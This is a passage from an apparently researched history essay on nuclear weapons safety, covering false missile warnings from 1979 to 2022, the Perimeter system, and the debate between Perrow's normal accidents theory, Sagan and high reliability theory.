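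The panel's hardest case was a new weapon, the navy's Trident II submarine missile, which carried its warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor to save space. The motor's propellant could detonate, and the W88 warheads around it contained conventional explosive. If somebody dropped a missile while loading it, fragments of the motor might hit a warhead in several places at once, a hazard that one-point safety does not cover.

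The navy's design dated from 1983, when officials judged that insensitive explosive would add almost nothing to safety because the missiles were so isolated during handling. They were also reluctant to accept the loss of performance, which would have been about a tenth of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some of each warhead's yield. A propellant that would not detonate would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The panel called for an urgent policy review but did not demand a redesign. It also noted that crews could avoid the loading danger by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube.

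Many of the panel's recommendations concerned who makes safety decisions. A one-star admiral chaired the main weapons safety committee, although some of its members had two stars, and the panel thought that raising an unwelcome problem could threaten the chair's career. It wanted independent "red teams" to look for flaws in every weapon and have direct access to the secretaries of defence and energy. In any dispute, the weapon's supporters should have to prove it safe, not just point to a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. This reversed officials' reasoning in the 1970s.

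The panel called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive, and regarded it as a technical solution to the problem of accidental arming. That praise seems fair. A crash that puts current on every wire in an aircraft could close an old arm/safe switch, but it should not open a path through two strong links, and the designers did not have to foresee the crash to protect against it. They also asked the armed forces to give up very little, unlike the advocates of insensitive explosive.

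The panel considered it physically impossible to confirm, for every contingency, that a weapon met the one-in-a-million limit. Stevens later wrote that the public should realise that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Scattered plutonium had no numerical limit. The panel estimated that if a typical warhead's explosive detonated, it could contaminate about a hundred square kilometres downwind, and that the cleanup would cost at least half a billion dollars.

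For the longer term, the panel suggested studying warheads that would keep a hardened plutonium capsule apart from the explosive until somebody armed the weapon. This was a modern version of the separation the United States had given up in the 1950s, and the panel thought it might justify relaxing Walske's rule against relying on a mechanical device for one-point safety. The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. Weaver notes that designers have since been much less able to make such changes, because they cannot test them and refurbished weapons often have to reuse old nuclear parts. Most of the later progress came from retiring old weapons and refitting the rest as they came due for modernisation.

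## False warnings, missing weapons and lost contact, 1979 to 2022

Coded locks and strong links do not protect against a launch order based on a false warning. This danger grew in the 1970s and 1980s, as the United States and then the Soviet Union prepared to fire land-based missiles before an enemy's missiles landed.

### Why both sides prepared to launch on warning

A missile fired from a Soviet silo would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In the early 1960s American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes in the 1970s, but a missile from a submarine near the coast might leave as little as three minutes. In that time officers had to judge whether the attack was real and reach the president, the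 president had to choose a response, and the order had to get to the missile crews. Robert Gates, a member of the White House staff in 1979 and later defence secretary, said the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

Some officials opposed launch on warning from the start. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a study from around 1960 in which National Security Council planners called it "essential" not to fire missiles on a false warning, because nobody could recall them. When an Air Force general argued for warning satellites because they would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was reportedly furious and answered that the United States would never do it, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

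By 1979 the American war plan included an option called launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs defined the same way as launch on warning. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported it as a deterrent, because Soviet planners could not then count on destroying American missiles in their silos. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted the option cancelled because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough". He added that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied, and that their explosions might destroy other American missiles arriving later.

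Blair traces launch on warning mainly to the fear of decapitation. Secret American studies, since declassified, had concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. The Soviet Union was also exposed, and Blair argues that neither side could count on absorbing an attack and then retaliating, so each prepared to order a launch while it still could. SAC's planners added to the pressure by assigning critical targets to land-based missiles, which would survive an attack only if they were launched early. A submarine's missile might also hit Washington within about six minutes, before anyone could reach the president. In Blair's view, this made even a quick launch unreliable and left both sides too ready to strike first in a crisis.

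The declassified documents support much of Blair's account, but they also show a simpler motive for launching on warning. A 1968 SAC history recommended it because Soviet submarines might otherwise prevent the missiles from leaving their silos. Moving missiles to sea would have addressed that problem but not Blair's concern, because a submarine that survives an attack still needs an order to fire. Blair goes further than the documents in claiming that the planners effectively took away the president's choice to wait. President Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should keep Soviet planners uncertain about it.

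Press (2019) argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that any state that fears for its command system may raise its alert level, disperse its weapons and hand launch authority to more people. Even an attack that only slows the system could provoke these steps, because it could look like the start of a disarming strike. Evidence about the Soviet side is thinner. Soviet planners seem at first to have considered their warning systems too poor for a quick launch, and Blair argues that quick launch became central once those systems improved.

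### Test data on live screens

Launch on warning is only as safe as the warnings are reliable. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the American warning system and explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that it looked for two different signs of an attack. Satellites detected the heat of a launch, and radars then tracked the missile. Something that caused a false alarm in one was unlikely to cause one in the other.

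Officers at four command posts conferred about any doubtful signal. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. If the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning organisation, still saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people. This happened four times between October 1979 and June 1980. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. By late 1980 no real alarm had led to one, although the National Security Archive reports that President Carter had rehearsed one in October 1977.

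On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens in Colorado showed a mass attack of 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. The attack was a test simulation that had somehow got into the live system and gone out automatically to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. The press blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. According to Blair, somebody had left the simulation in a backup computer, which later took over from the main one. NORAD's commander eventually admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

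Brown's report to Carter, attached to the White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), explains that the alarm stopped because sensor data contradicted NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but neither the satellites nor the radars that should have been tracking them detected any. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received data directly from some of these sensors, noticed the mismatch within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts the time until NORAD's own formal assessment.

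Accounts of the American reaction conflict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that bomber crews boarded their aircraft and missile crews went on the highest alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had a reason to play down the incident, but Carter could have checked such a plain statement, so it is probably the better evidence. Everyone agrees that NORAD sent up fighters. Brown also wrote that the president's airborne command post took off, but a member of its crew told Blair that it only taxied.

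The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by a press report that nobody had told America's top leaders about it. Odom dismissed the protest in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, disliked the American reply and wrote that such alarms were not rare and officials had become complacent about them.

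Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Less than four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice passed as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). First, a computer at a radar site classified a simulated missile as real. The next day, after a mistaken instruction, an operator at a satellite station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. In both cases a general was watching the test and staff spotted the error at once, so no forces reacted. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site that cost $16 million.

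### The 46-cent chip

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared and then showed missiles coming from Soviet silos, while the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at each post showed a different attack.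 An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Officers dealt with this alarm without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

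In a well-known story from these months, as Gates tells it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979 when it published its documents in 2012. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, but a copy of the same article, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dates it to November.

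June seems more likely than November. The hour fits, and a chip that turned zeros into twos could have produced the figure of 2,200. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night and found it "eerie". But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which were part of the November alarm, so someone may have misremembered the two alarms as one. The claim that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter rests on his own recollection, and a launch would have required further steps after the call.

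Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. They had a good argument. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from attack without committing anyone to launch one, and many more people would have had to act before a weapon left the ground.

The alarms also exposed poor design. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts, and SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. Under most conditions, SAC's officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before acting. GAO's report to Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), called the failures of November and June preventable. GAO (1985) reported that false events were still occurring.

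Pentagon reporters asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American alert on their screens and raised their own alert level in response. An American official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as those of the United States.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not detected anything. By his own account, he could be sure only about 23 minutes later, when no missile had landed. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

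Petrov was right, but his reasoning would not have worked for every alarm. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed the kind of huge attack that he considered believable. A small first salvo could also make sense if a few warheads could cut off a country's leaders.

Popular accounts may go too far in crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and his superiors would have had their own chance to notice that the radars had detected no missiles. But a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, relations were very bad, and a report from him as duty officer that the attack was real would have made it harder for them to wait.

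A real rocket set off the Russian alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm ended within minutes, once officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

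President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device through which a Russian leader would authorise a launch. Most experts accept this. But a senior general who was on duty in Russia's missile forces at the time told Blair that the alarm was over before anyone contacted Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin then re-enacted it with himself in charge to look strong during the war in Chechnya. Yeltsin had a political motive to exaggerate, and the general had a motive to suggest that the missile forces had handled the problem themselves. Without documents, it isn't possible to say whether Yeltsin came close to a decision that day.

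### Perimeter

American presidents had partly answered the threat of decapitation with predelegation. Soviet leaders disliked giving generals that much freedom, so their engineers instead built Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985.

Valery Yarynich, who helped develop the Soviet Perimeter system, described how it was meant to work. A senior official would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected an attack, the system would check whether its line to the General Staff still worked. If it did, and no further explosions followed for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down. If the line was dead, authority to launch would pass to officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit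 launch orders to the missiles below.

Soviet insiders disagreed about whether the system needed a human decision to launch. One general said in 1992 that it would launch everything automatically. Another said the leadership had considered automatic launch and rejected it as too dangerous. Most later accounts, including Yarynich's, describe a semi-automatic system in which people in the bunker make the final decision. The National Security Archive notes that only the Russian authorities could settle the matter, by releasing documents.

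Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country would still retaliate if the warning proved true. This is a serious answer to the pressure Blair describes, and it does not require anyone to trust a satellite. But it leaves the last decision to a few junior people underground, who have lost contact with everyone above them and know little beyond what the sensors report. An accidental nuclear explosion during a crisis, combined with a communications failure, might look the same to them as a decapitating attack. They could refuse to fire, but their training and the system's design would both push them to do it.

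### Lost custody and lost contact

In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The crew flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, believing them to be unarmed. For about 36 hours nobody in the Air Force knew that the warheads were missing. Blair notes that the rules allowed nuclear weapons to be carried by air over the United States, contrary to the common claim that the flight broke a ban. The failure was in custody, because guards and two-person rules apply only to weapons that people know to be nuclear. The safety devices inside the warheads still protected against an accidental explosion.

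Air Force launch crews lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming for 45 minutes on 23 October 2010. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*, John Noonan, a former launch officer, blamed one bad circuit board. He had seen crews lose contact with a single missile only three or four times in about 300 shifts.

Public debate centred on whether the United States could still have fired the missiles. Blair, writing in Time, was more concerned about whether it could have stopped an improper launch. A launch command sent improperly by one crew, or by an intruder in the network, takes effect only after about 30 minutes, so that other crews can cancel it. During the breakdown the other crews could not have cancelled it, and security teams could not have reached all 50 silos in time to insert safety pins. The Pentagon dismissed this scenario. Blair also called it remote,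 because an intruder would have needed valid unlock codes at the right moment. But the cancellation procedure exists for that unlikely case, and a single fault had disabled it for longer than the delay.

On 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. The missile, which had no warhead, flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction. That August, it dismissed three officers for departing from procedures.

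Unlike Petrov, Pakistan's radar operators were tracking a real missile, but it was not part of an attack. A second sensor could only have confirmed what they saw. They needed to know what India intended, and India could have explained by telephone, but no call came in time. The two countries were not in a crisis, and the single missile was not heading for anything obviously important. Press counts Pakistan among the states that rely on nuclear weapons to offset an enemy's stronger conventional forces, so in wartime Pakistan might have interpreted the same flight path very differently.

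### How much depended on human judgement

Brown told Carter that the November 1979 alarm had vindicated a system that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". A rough calculation helps show how much credit the design deserves. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs on one day in 140, about the rate of threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980. Suppose also that a real attack would always set off the alarm, and that a second, independent warning system would miss only one real attack in a hundred. How strongly an officer should believe the alarm then depends heavily on how likely an attack was that day.

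| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Chance if the second system sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (an ordinary day) | about 1 in 7,000 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 1 in 100 (a severe crisis) | about 59 in 100 | about 1.4 in 100 |

Officers are right to doubt almost any alarm on an ordinary day, but in a severe crisis a calm and sensible officer with a single source of data should think an attack more likely than not. A second source helps the officer tell a false alarm from a real attack. The United States had deliberately provided one by sending some sensor data straight to SAC and the Pentagon, and to that extent human judgement was a designed safeguard. But it was luck that all the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when an attack was improbable. It is also unclear whether a president in a crisis would think a 1.4% chance of attack low enough to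 wait and risk losing the missiles.

Hart and Goldwater also worried about the "always" side of the dilemma. Officers had become good at recognising bad data, but the senators doubted that these officers could respond properly to a real attack if stray data came first.

The first of the four threat assessment conferences shows how informal the judgement could be. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski how chilling it was to hear NORAD's assurances and wonder what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes". The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint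 Chiefs into the call. The officer considered it but held off, partly because no second radar had confirmed the track and partly because the predicted time of impact passed and nothing happened. A president who meant to launch before the first missile landed could not have waited for that last piece of evidence.

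## Are such accidents normal? Perrow, Sagan and their critics, 1984 to 2026

After test data appeared on NORAD's live screens in November 1979, the defence secretary assured the president that new rules had removed the danger. Within four months it had happened twice more. Carelessness, poor design or bad luck might each explain this, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems produce accidents because of how their parts fit together, and that careful staff and extra safeguards cannot prevent all of them. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

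### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. It depends on two properties of systems. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others because the steps follow a fixed order with little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but coupled loosely enough that it can usually correct a mistake the next term. Perrow expected serious accidents in systems with both properties, because small faults combine in unfamiliar ways and their effects spread before anyone works out what is happening.

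The two properties also call for opposite kinds of organisation. When a complex system behaves strangely, the people closest to it need freedom to investigate and improvise, because headquarters can't write instructions for a problem nobody foresaw. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for this, and one person's improvisation may wreck something elsewhere, so everyone has to follow a response the centre fixed in advance. Nuclear warning needs both kinds of organisation. In June 1980 SAC's duty officer followed standing instructions and sent bomber crews to their aircraft, although NORAD had no sign of a launch. In October 1979 the Pentagon's duty officer departed from the rules and kept a false alarm from senior officials. That turned out well, but the same hesitation during a real attack could have used up most of the president's time to decide.

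Perrow especially doubted the usual remedy of adding more warnings and safeguards, because each one brings new parts that can interact with the old ones. One of his examples, retold in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), is the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

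A made-up example shows how adding a safeguard can raise the risk of an accident. Suppose that a fault will cause an accident unless a safeguard catches it, and that each safeguard independently misses one fault in ten but also has a one-in-500 chance of causing an accident itself. With one safeguard, the total risk is about 10.2%. A second cuts it to 1.4% and a third to 0.7%, but a fourth raises it to 0.81%. Bench tests cannot establish the chance that a real safeguard will cause an accident, or the chance of a common-cause failure.

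An extra safeguard can also make a false alarm more convincing. On 24 November 1961 SAC's headquarters lost all contact with NORAD and with the three radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. According to a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, the links used several supposedly independent routes, including commercial telephone lines. They seemed unlikely to all fail at once by chance, so an attack looked more plausible than if a single line had gone dead. SAC's bomber crews started their engines. In fact all the routes passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

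Another redundant safeguard resolved the false alarm. A B-52 flying near the radar station at Thule contacted it by radio and reported that no attack had taken place. The same precaution later came close to causing a much worse false alarm, when a bomber on this kind of patrol crashed at Thule in 1968.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has also applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites. Extra guards may share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or make managers feel safe enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. Sagan accepts Bunn's reply, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

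### The case for reliable organisations

High reliability theory came from researchers who studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including air traffic control and two American aircraft carriers. They concluded that good design and management can make up for human weakness. The leaders of these organisations give safety a high priority. The organisations duplicate people as well as equipment, so on a carrier at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Constant training teaches everyone the same responses, which lets senior officers trust juniors to act alone. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. The organisations also study their mistakes, and use simulations to learn about those that would be too dangerous to make in practice.

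This is a serious answer to Perrow. The theory allows for parts failing and people making mistakes, as long as the organisation catches the error in time. American nuclear forces had the two-person rule, separate satellites and radars, frequent drills and ample money. They also learned from failures. Engineers redesigned the warheads after the crashes of the 1960s, and NORAD moved its testing to a separate site after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. None of the dozens of weapons accidents caused a nuclear explosion. A history that lists only the failures and omits the safeguards that worked will make any organisation's safety record look like luck.

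But the evidence for the theory comes from places with plenty of slack. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers did so in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flying in bad weather. NORAD officers cannot choose when an attack comes. The researchers also described crews who knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", so the carriers were hardly complex in Perrow's sense. These studies show that a well-run organisation can be very safe when it has time and understands its equipment, and Perrow would probably have agreed.

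### Why Sagan chose American nuclear command

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists. He explains in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that the American military is widely seen as highly professional and under strong civilian control. If it had serious safety problems, other countries' forces would probably have worse ones. However, a nuclear command system is necessarily complex, and its designers couple it tightly so that it can retaliate promptly.

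*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reprints Sagan's comparison of the theories. They disagree mainly on these points.

| Subject | High reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other aims |
| Redundancy | Makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
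| Authority | People on the spot can respond quickly and flexibly | Complexity calls for local decisions, tight coupling for central ones |
| Training | Constant practice keeps performance high | Nobody can train for what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Trial and error works, with help from simulations | Denial, faulty reports and rewritten history get in the way |

By 1993 there had been no accidental nuclear detonation or nuclear war, which seemed to favour high reliability theory. Sagan therefore looked at near-accidents and what organisations did after them.

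### Four incidents from October 1962

In October 1962, after discovering Soviet missiles in Cuba, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, in fact a bear, climbing the fence. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed that war had begun. Officers checked with Duluth, and a car raced from the command centre to stop the aircraft, which were already moving down the runway.

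This comes close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. The alarm at Duluth worked as intended, and the bad wiring at Volk Field was harmless until somebody used the alarm. The ban on drills, presumably a precaution against confusion, made the false signal more believable. But the fighters were meant for shooting down bombers. If they had taken off, they would have carried nuclear weapons over Wisconsin with no enemy to fire at, and several more things would have had to go wrong to start a war.

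At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles. At four in the morning on 26 October, the base launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody in Washington gave a further order, and nobody there seems to have known about the launch. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account, in which the missile was an Atlas, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calls it a Titan.

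Sagan worried that Soviet intelligence might have learned of the warheads and then mistaken the launch for an attack. That risk depended on what Soviet observers could see, and Krepon notes in the same piece that Moscow had no warning satellite in orbit in 1962. Nothing malfunctioned at Vandenberg, either. The launch shows poor coordination at a very bad moment, but of the four cases it is the weakest evidence that war was near.

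At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews were hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service. Sagan writes that officers rigged the missiles so they could launch them independently, in serious breach of the safety rules, and that somebody altered the evidence before an investigation to hide this from higher authorities. Connor's newspaper report *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, published before the book came out, presented the finding as officers going around the president. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list gives a more mundane explanation, that the base had no armed guards to bring the launch equipment and codes from their usual separate store, so staff left everything in the silo, where one person could have launched an armed missile.

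The accounts differ about motive, but in both, people at the base could launch without authorisation. Kennedy had ordered locks for NATO's weapons four months earlier, but they would not have helped here. Pressure to have missiles ready quickly had led to the removal of a safeguard that everybody understood. That fits Sagan's view of organisations better than Perrow's emphasis on hidden interactions.

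The most worrying of the four happened just before nine in the morning on 28 October. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for a real attack and told NORAD that a missile would hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Other radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating. The facility that normally told the station about passing satellites had been assigned other work during the crisis. The alarm ended after the predicted time had passed and nobody had reported an explosion.

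That afternoon, operators at a new radar station in Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the message came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable. The alarm again lost credibility when nothing exploded.

A defender of high reliability theory can say that somebody caught every one of these errors before anyone fired a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly notes that several things have to go wrong before a nuclear launch or explosion, and that in most incidents only one or two did. But how each error was caught matters. At Volk Field, a quick check and a fast car stopped it, which is roughly the alert, flexible response that the theory predicts. At Moorestown, the crisis had disabled the designed checks, and the operators learned that the alarm was false when no explosion came. Alarms are also hardest to dismiss in a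 severe crisis like this one.

### Interests, blame and slow learning

Perrow's theory is mostly about structure, and Sagan added politics. Groups within a large organisation want different things, such as a bigger budget, more independence or promotion, and can take risks to get them that the organisation as a whole should not. SAC sent its own bomber to watch over Thule partly because it wanted a source of warning it controlled, although NORAD already had sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. Organisations also add safeguards after an accident because they need to be seen to do something.

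Blame has a similar effect on learning. Senior people have reason to find a junior operator at fault, since this clears them and firing an operator usually costs less than changing a system. Operators know this, so they have reason to keep quiet. Sagan thinks strong discipline and loyalty, which high reliability theorists admire, can make matters worse by encouraging cover-ups and contempt for outsiders. Malmstrom is a clear example if his account of it is right. India dismissed three officers over the missile it fired into Pakistan in 2022, which may be another case of blame falling on people low in the hierarchy, although the officers may simply have been at fault.

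Rewards for good safety work can also lead people to create hazards. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported finding a virus in the computer that ran the safety systems. Investigators concluded that the programmer had planted it to earn a bonus for improving safety.

Sagan concluded that the military learned very little from the incidents of October 1962 and repeated the same accident-prone operations when American forces went on alert during the Middle East war of October 1973. On 25 October that year, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan set off the whole base's alarm. B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer recalled them.

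"Very little" seems slightly too harsh, because American organisations did learn from accidents. On the afternoon of the Vandenberg launch, a test missile fired from Florida briefly worried the radar operators at Moorestown. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, officials then ordered that warning stations be told about such launches in advance. But learning often took decades, and in the meantime the same accident could happen again. Test data caused a false alarm in 1962, yet NORAD did not have a separate test site until after the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Goldsboro exposed the weakness of the old arming switch in 1961, yet nearly half the stockpile still lacked the modern safety devices in 1990.

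Sagan concluded that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety", as quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He did not think that the people involved were incompetent. Such limits are more worrying than incompetence, because an owner can replace incompetent staff.

### Newer nuclear states

Waltz drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He argued that every nuclear state had begun with crude forces and managed to control them, and that new ones would look after their weapons because they "have every incentive to do so". One incentive was that an accidental strike on another country could bring retaliation.

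Sagan answered that an incentive to be safe does not by itself make an organisation safe. He expected newer nuclear states to run greater risks, because many have less money for safety devices, develop their weapons in secret and are next to their likely enemies, which leaves them very little warning time. UN inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought it so unstable that a rifle bullet might set it off. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a test missile carrying a live nuclear warhead eight hundred kilometres across its own territory. The marshal in charge knew the risk but wanted a dramatic success to protect the programme from political radicals.

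Iraq also shows how a small state may delegate. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave commanders advance authority to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. They might have judged this by sight, or from losing contact with the capital. In January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing a blast so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington. A soldier mistook the blast for a nuclear strike and announced over an open radio channel that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait", and an Iraqi commander might have made the same mistake.

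Waltz's argument is stronger for a state that has only a few weapons and stores them disassembled, since less can go wrong. Sagan agreed on this point, and thought the United States and Russia should become more like the newer nuclear states, with small arsenals, disassembled weapons and civilian control of the warheads. This is close to the American system of the late 1940s and, like that system, leaves weapons less ready for use.

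### Can anything refute the theory?

Normal accidents theory does not predict how often accidents should happen. A century without an accidental detonation would therefore not refute it, because supporters could always argue that too little time had passed, though a detonation tomorrow would seem to confirm it. There is also no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to conclude that the system must have been highly complex and tightly coupled.

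High reliability theory has a similar weakness. One of its leading researchers defined a highly reliable organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues observe that it is hard to think of an organisation that would fail this test, because critics can imagine a possible failure in every second of dangerous work. A better measure would be the accident rate for a given activity over a given time, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is rather dangerous.

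Perrow's claim is easier to test if it is restated as a prediction that loosening a system should reduce its accidents. He moved some way towards this in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), where he accepted that difficult structural changes, such as dividing a system into units joined by monitored links, can make it less vulnerable. If that is right, accidents are inevitable only as long as the owner keeps the structure. For nuclear weapons, the obvious way to loosen the system is to take missiles off high alert, which some governments have long urged. That would mean giving up part of the "always" in the always/never dilemma.

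### Leveson and accidents without failures

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote *Beyond Normal Accidents*, thinks Perrow described the problem well but gave up on solving it too soon. She agrees that redundancy adds complexity, but considers it only one way to make a system safe, and among the least effective. A designer can also remove the hazard, use a less dangerous material, simplify the system or add an interlock, which physically prevents a dangerous combination of steps. Designers can even protect people from accidents they did not foresee, as a shipbuilder does by providing lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

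Leveson also separates reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system made entirely of reliable parts can still be dangerous. The Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. Lowering its legs produced a brief signal that the software treated as a landing, so the software shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the engineers had not planned for the interaction between them.

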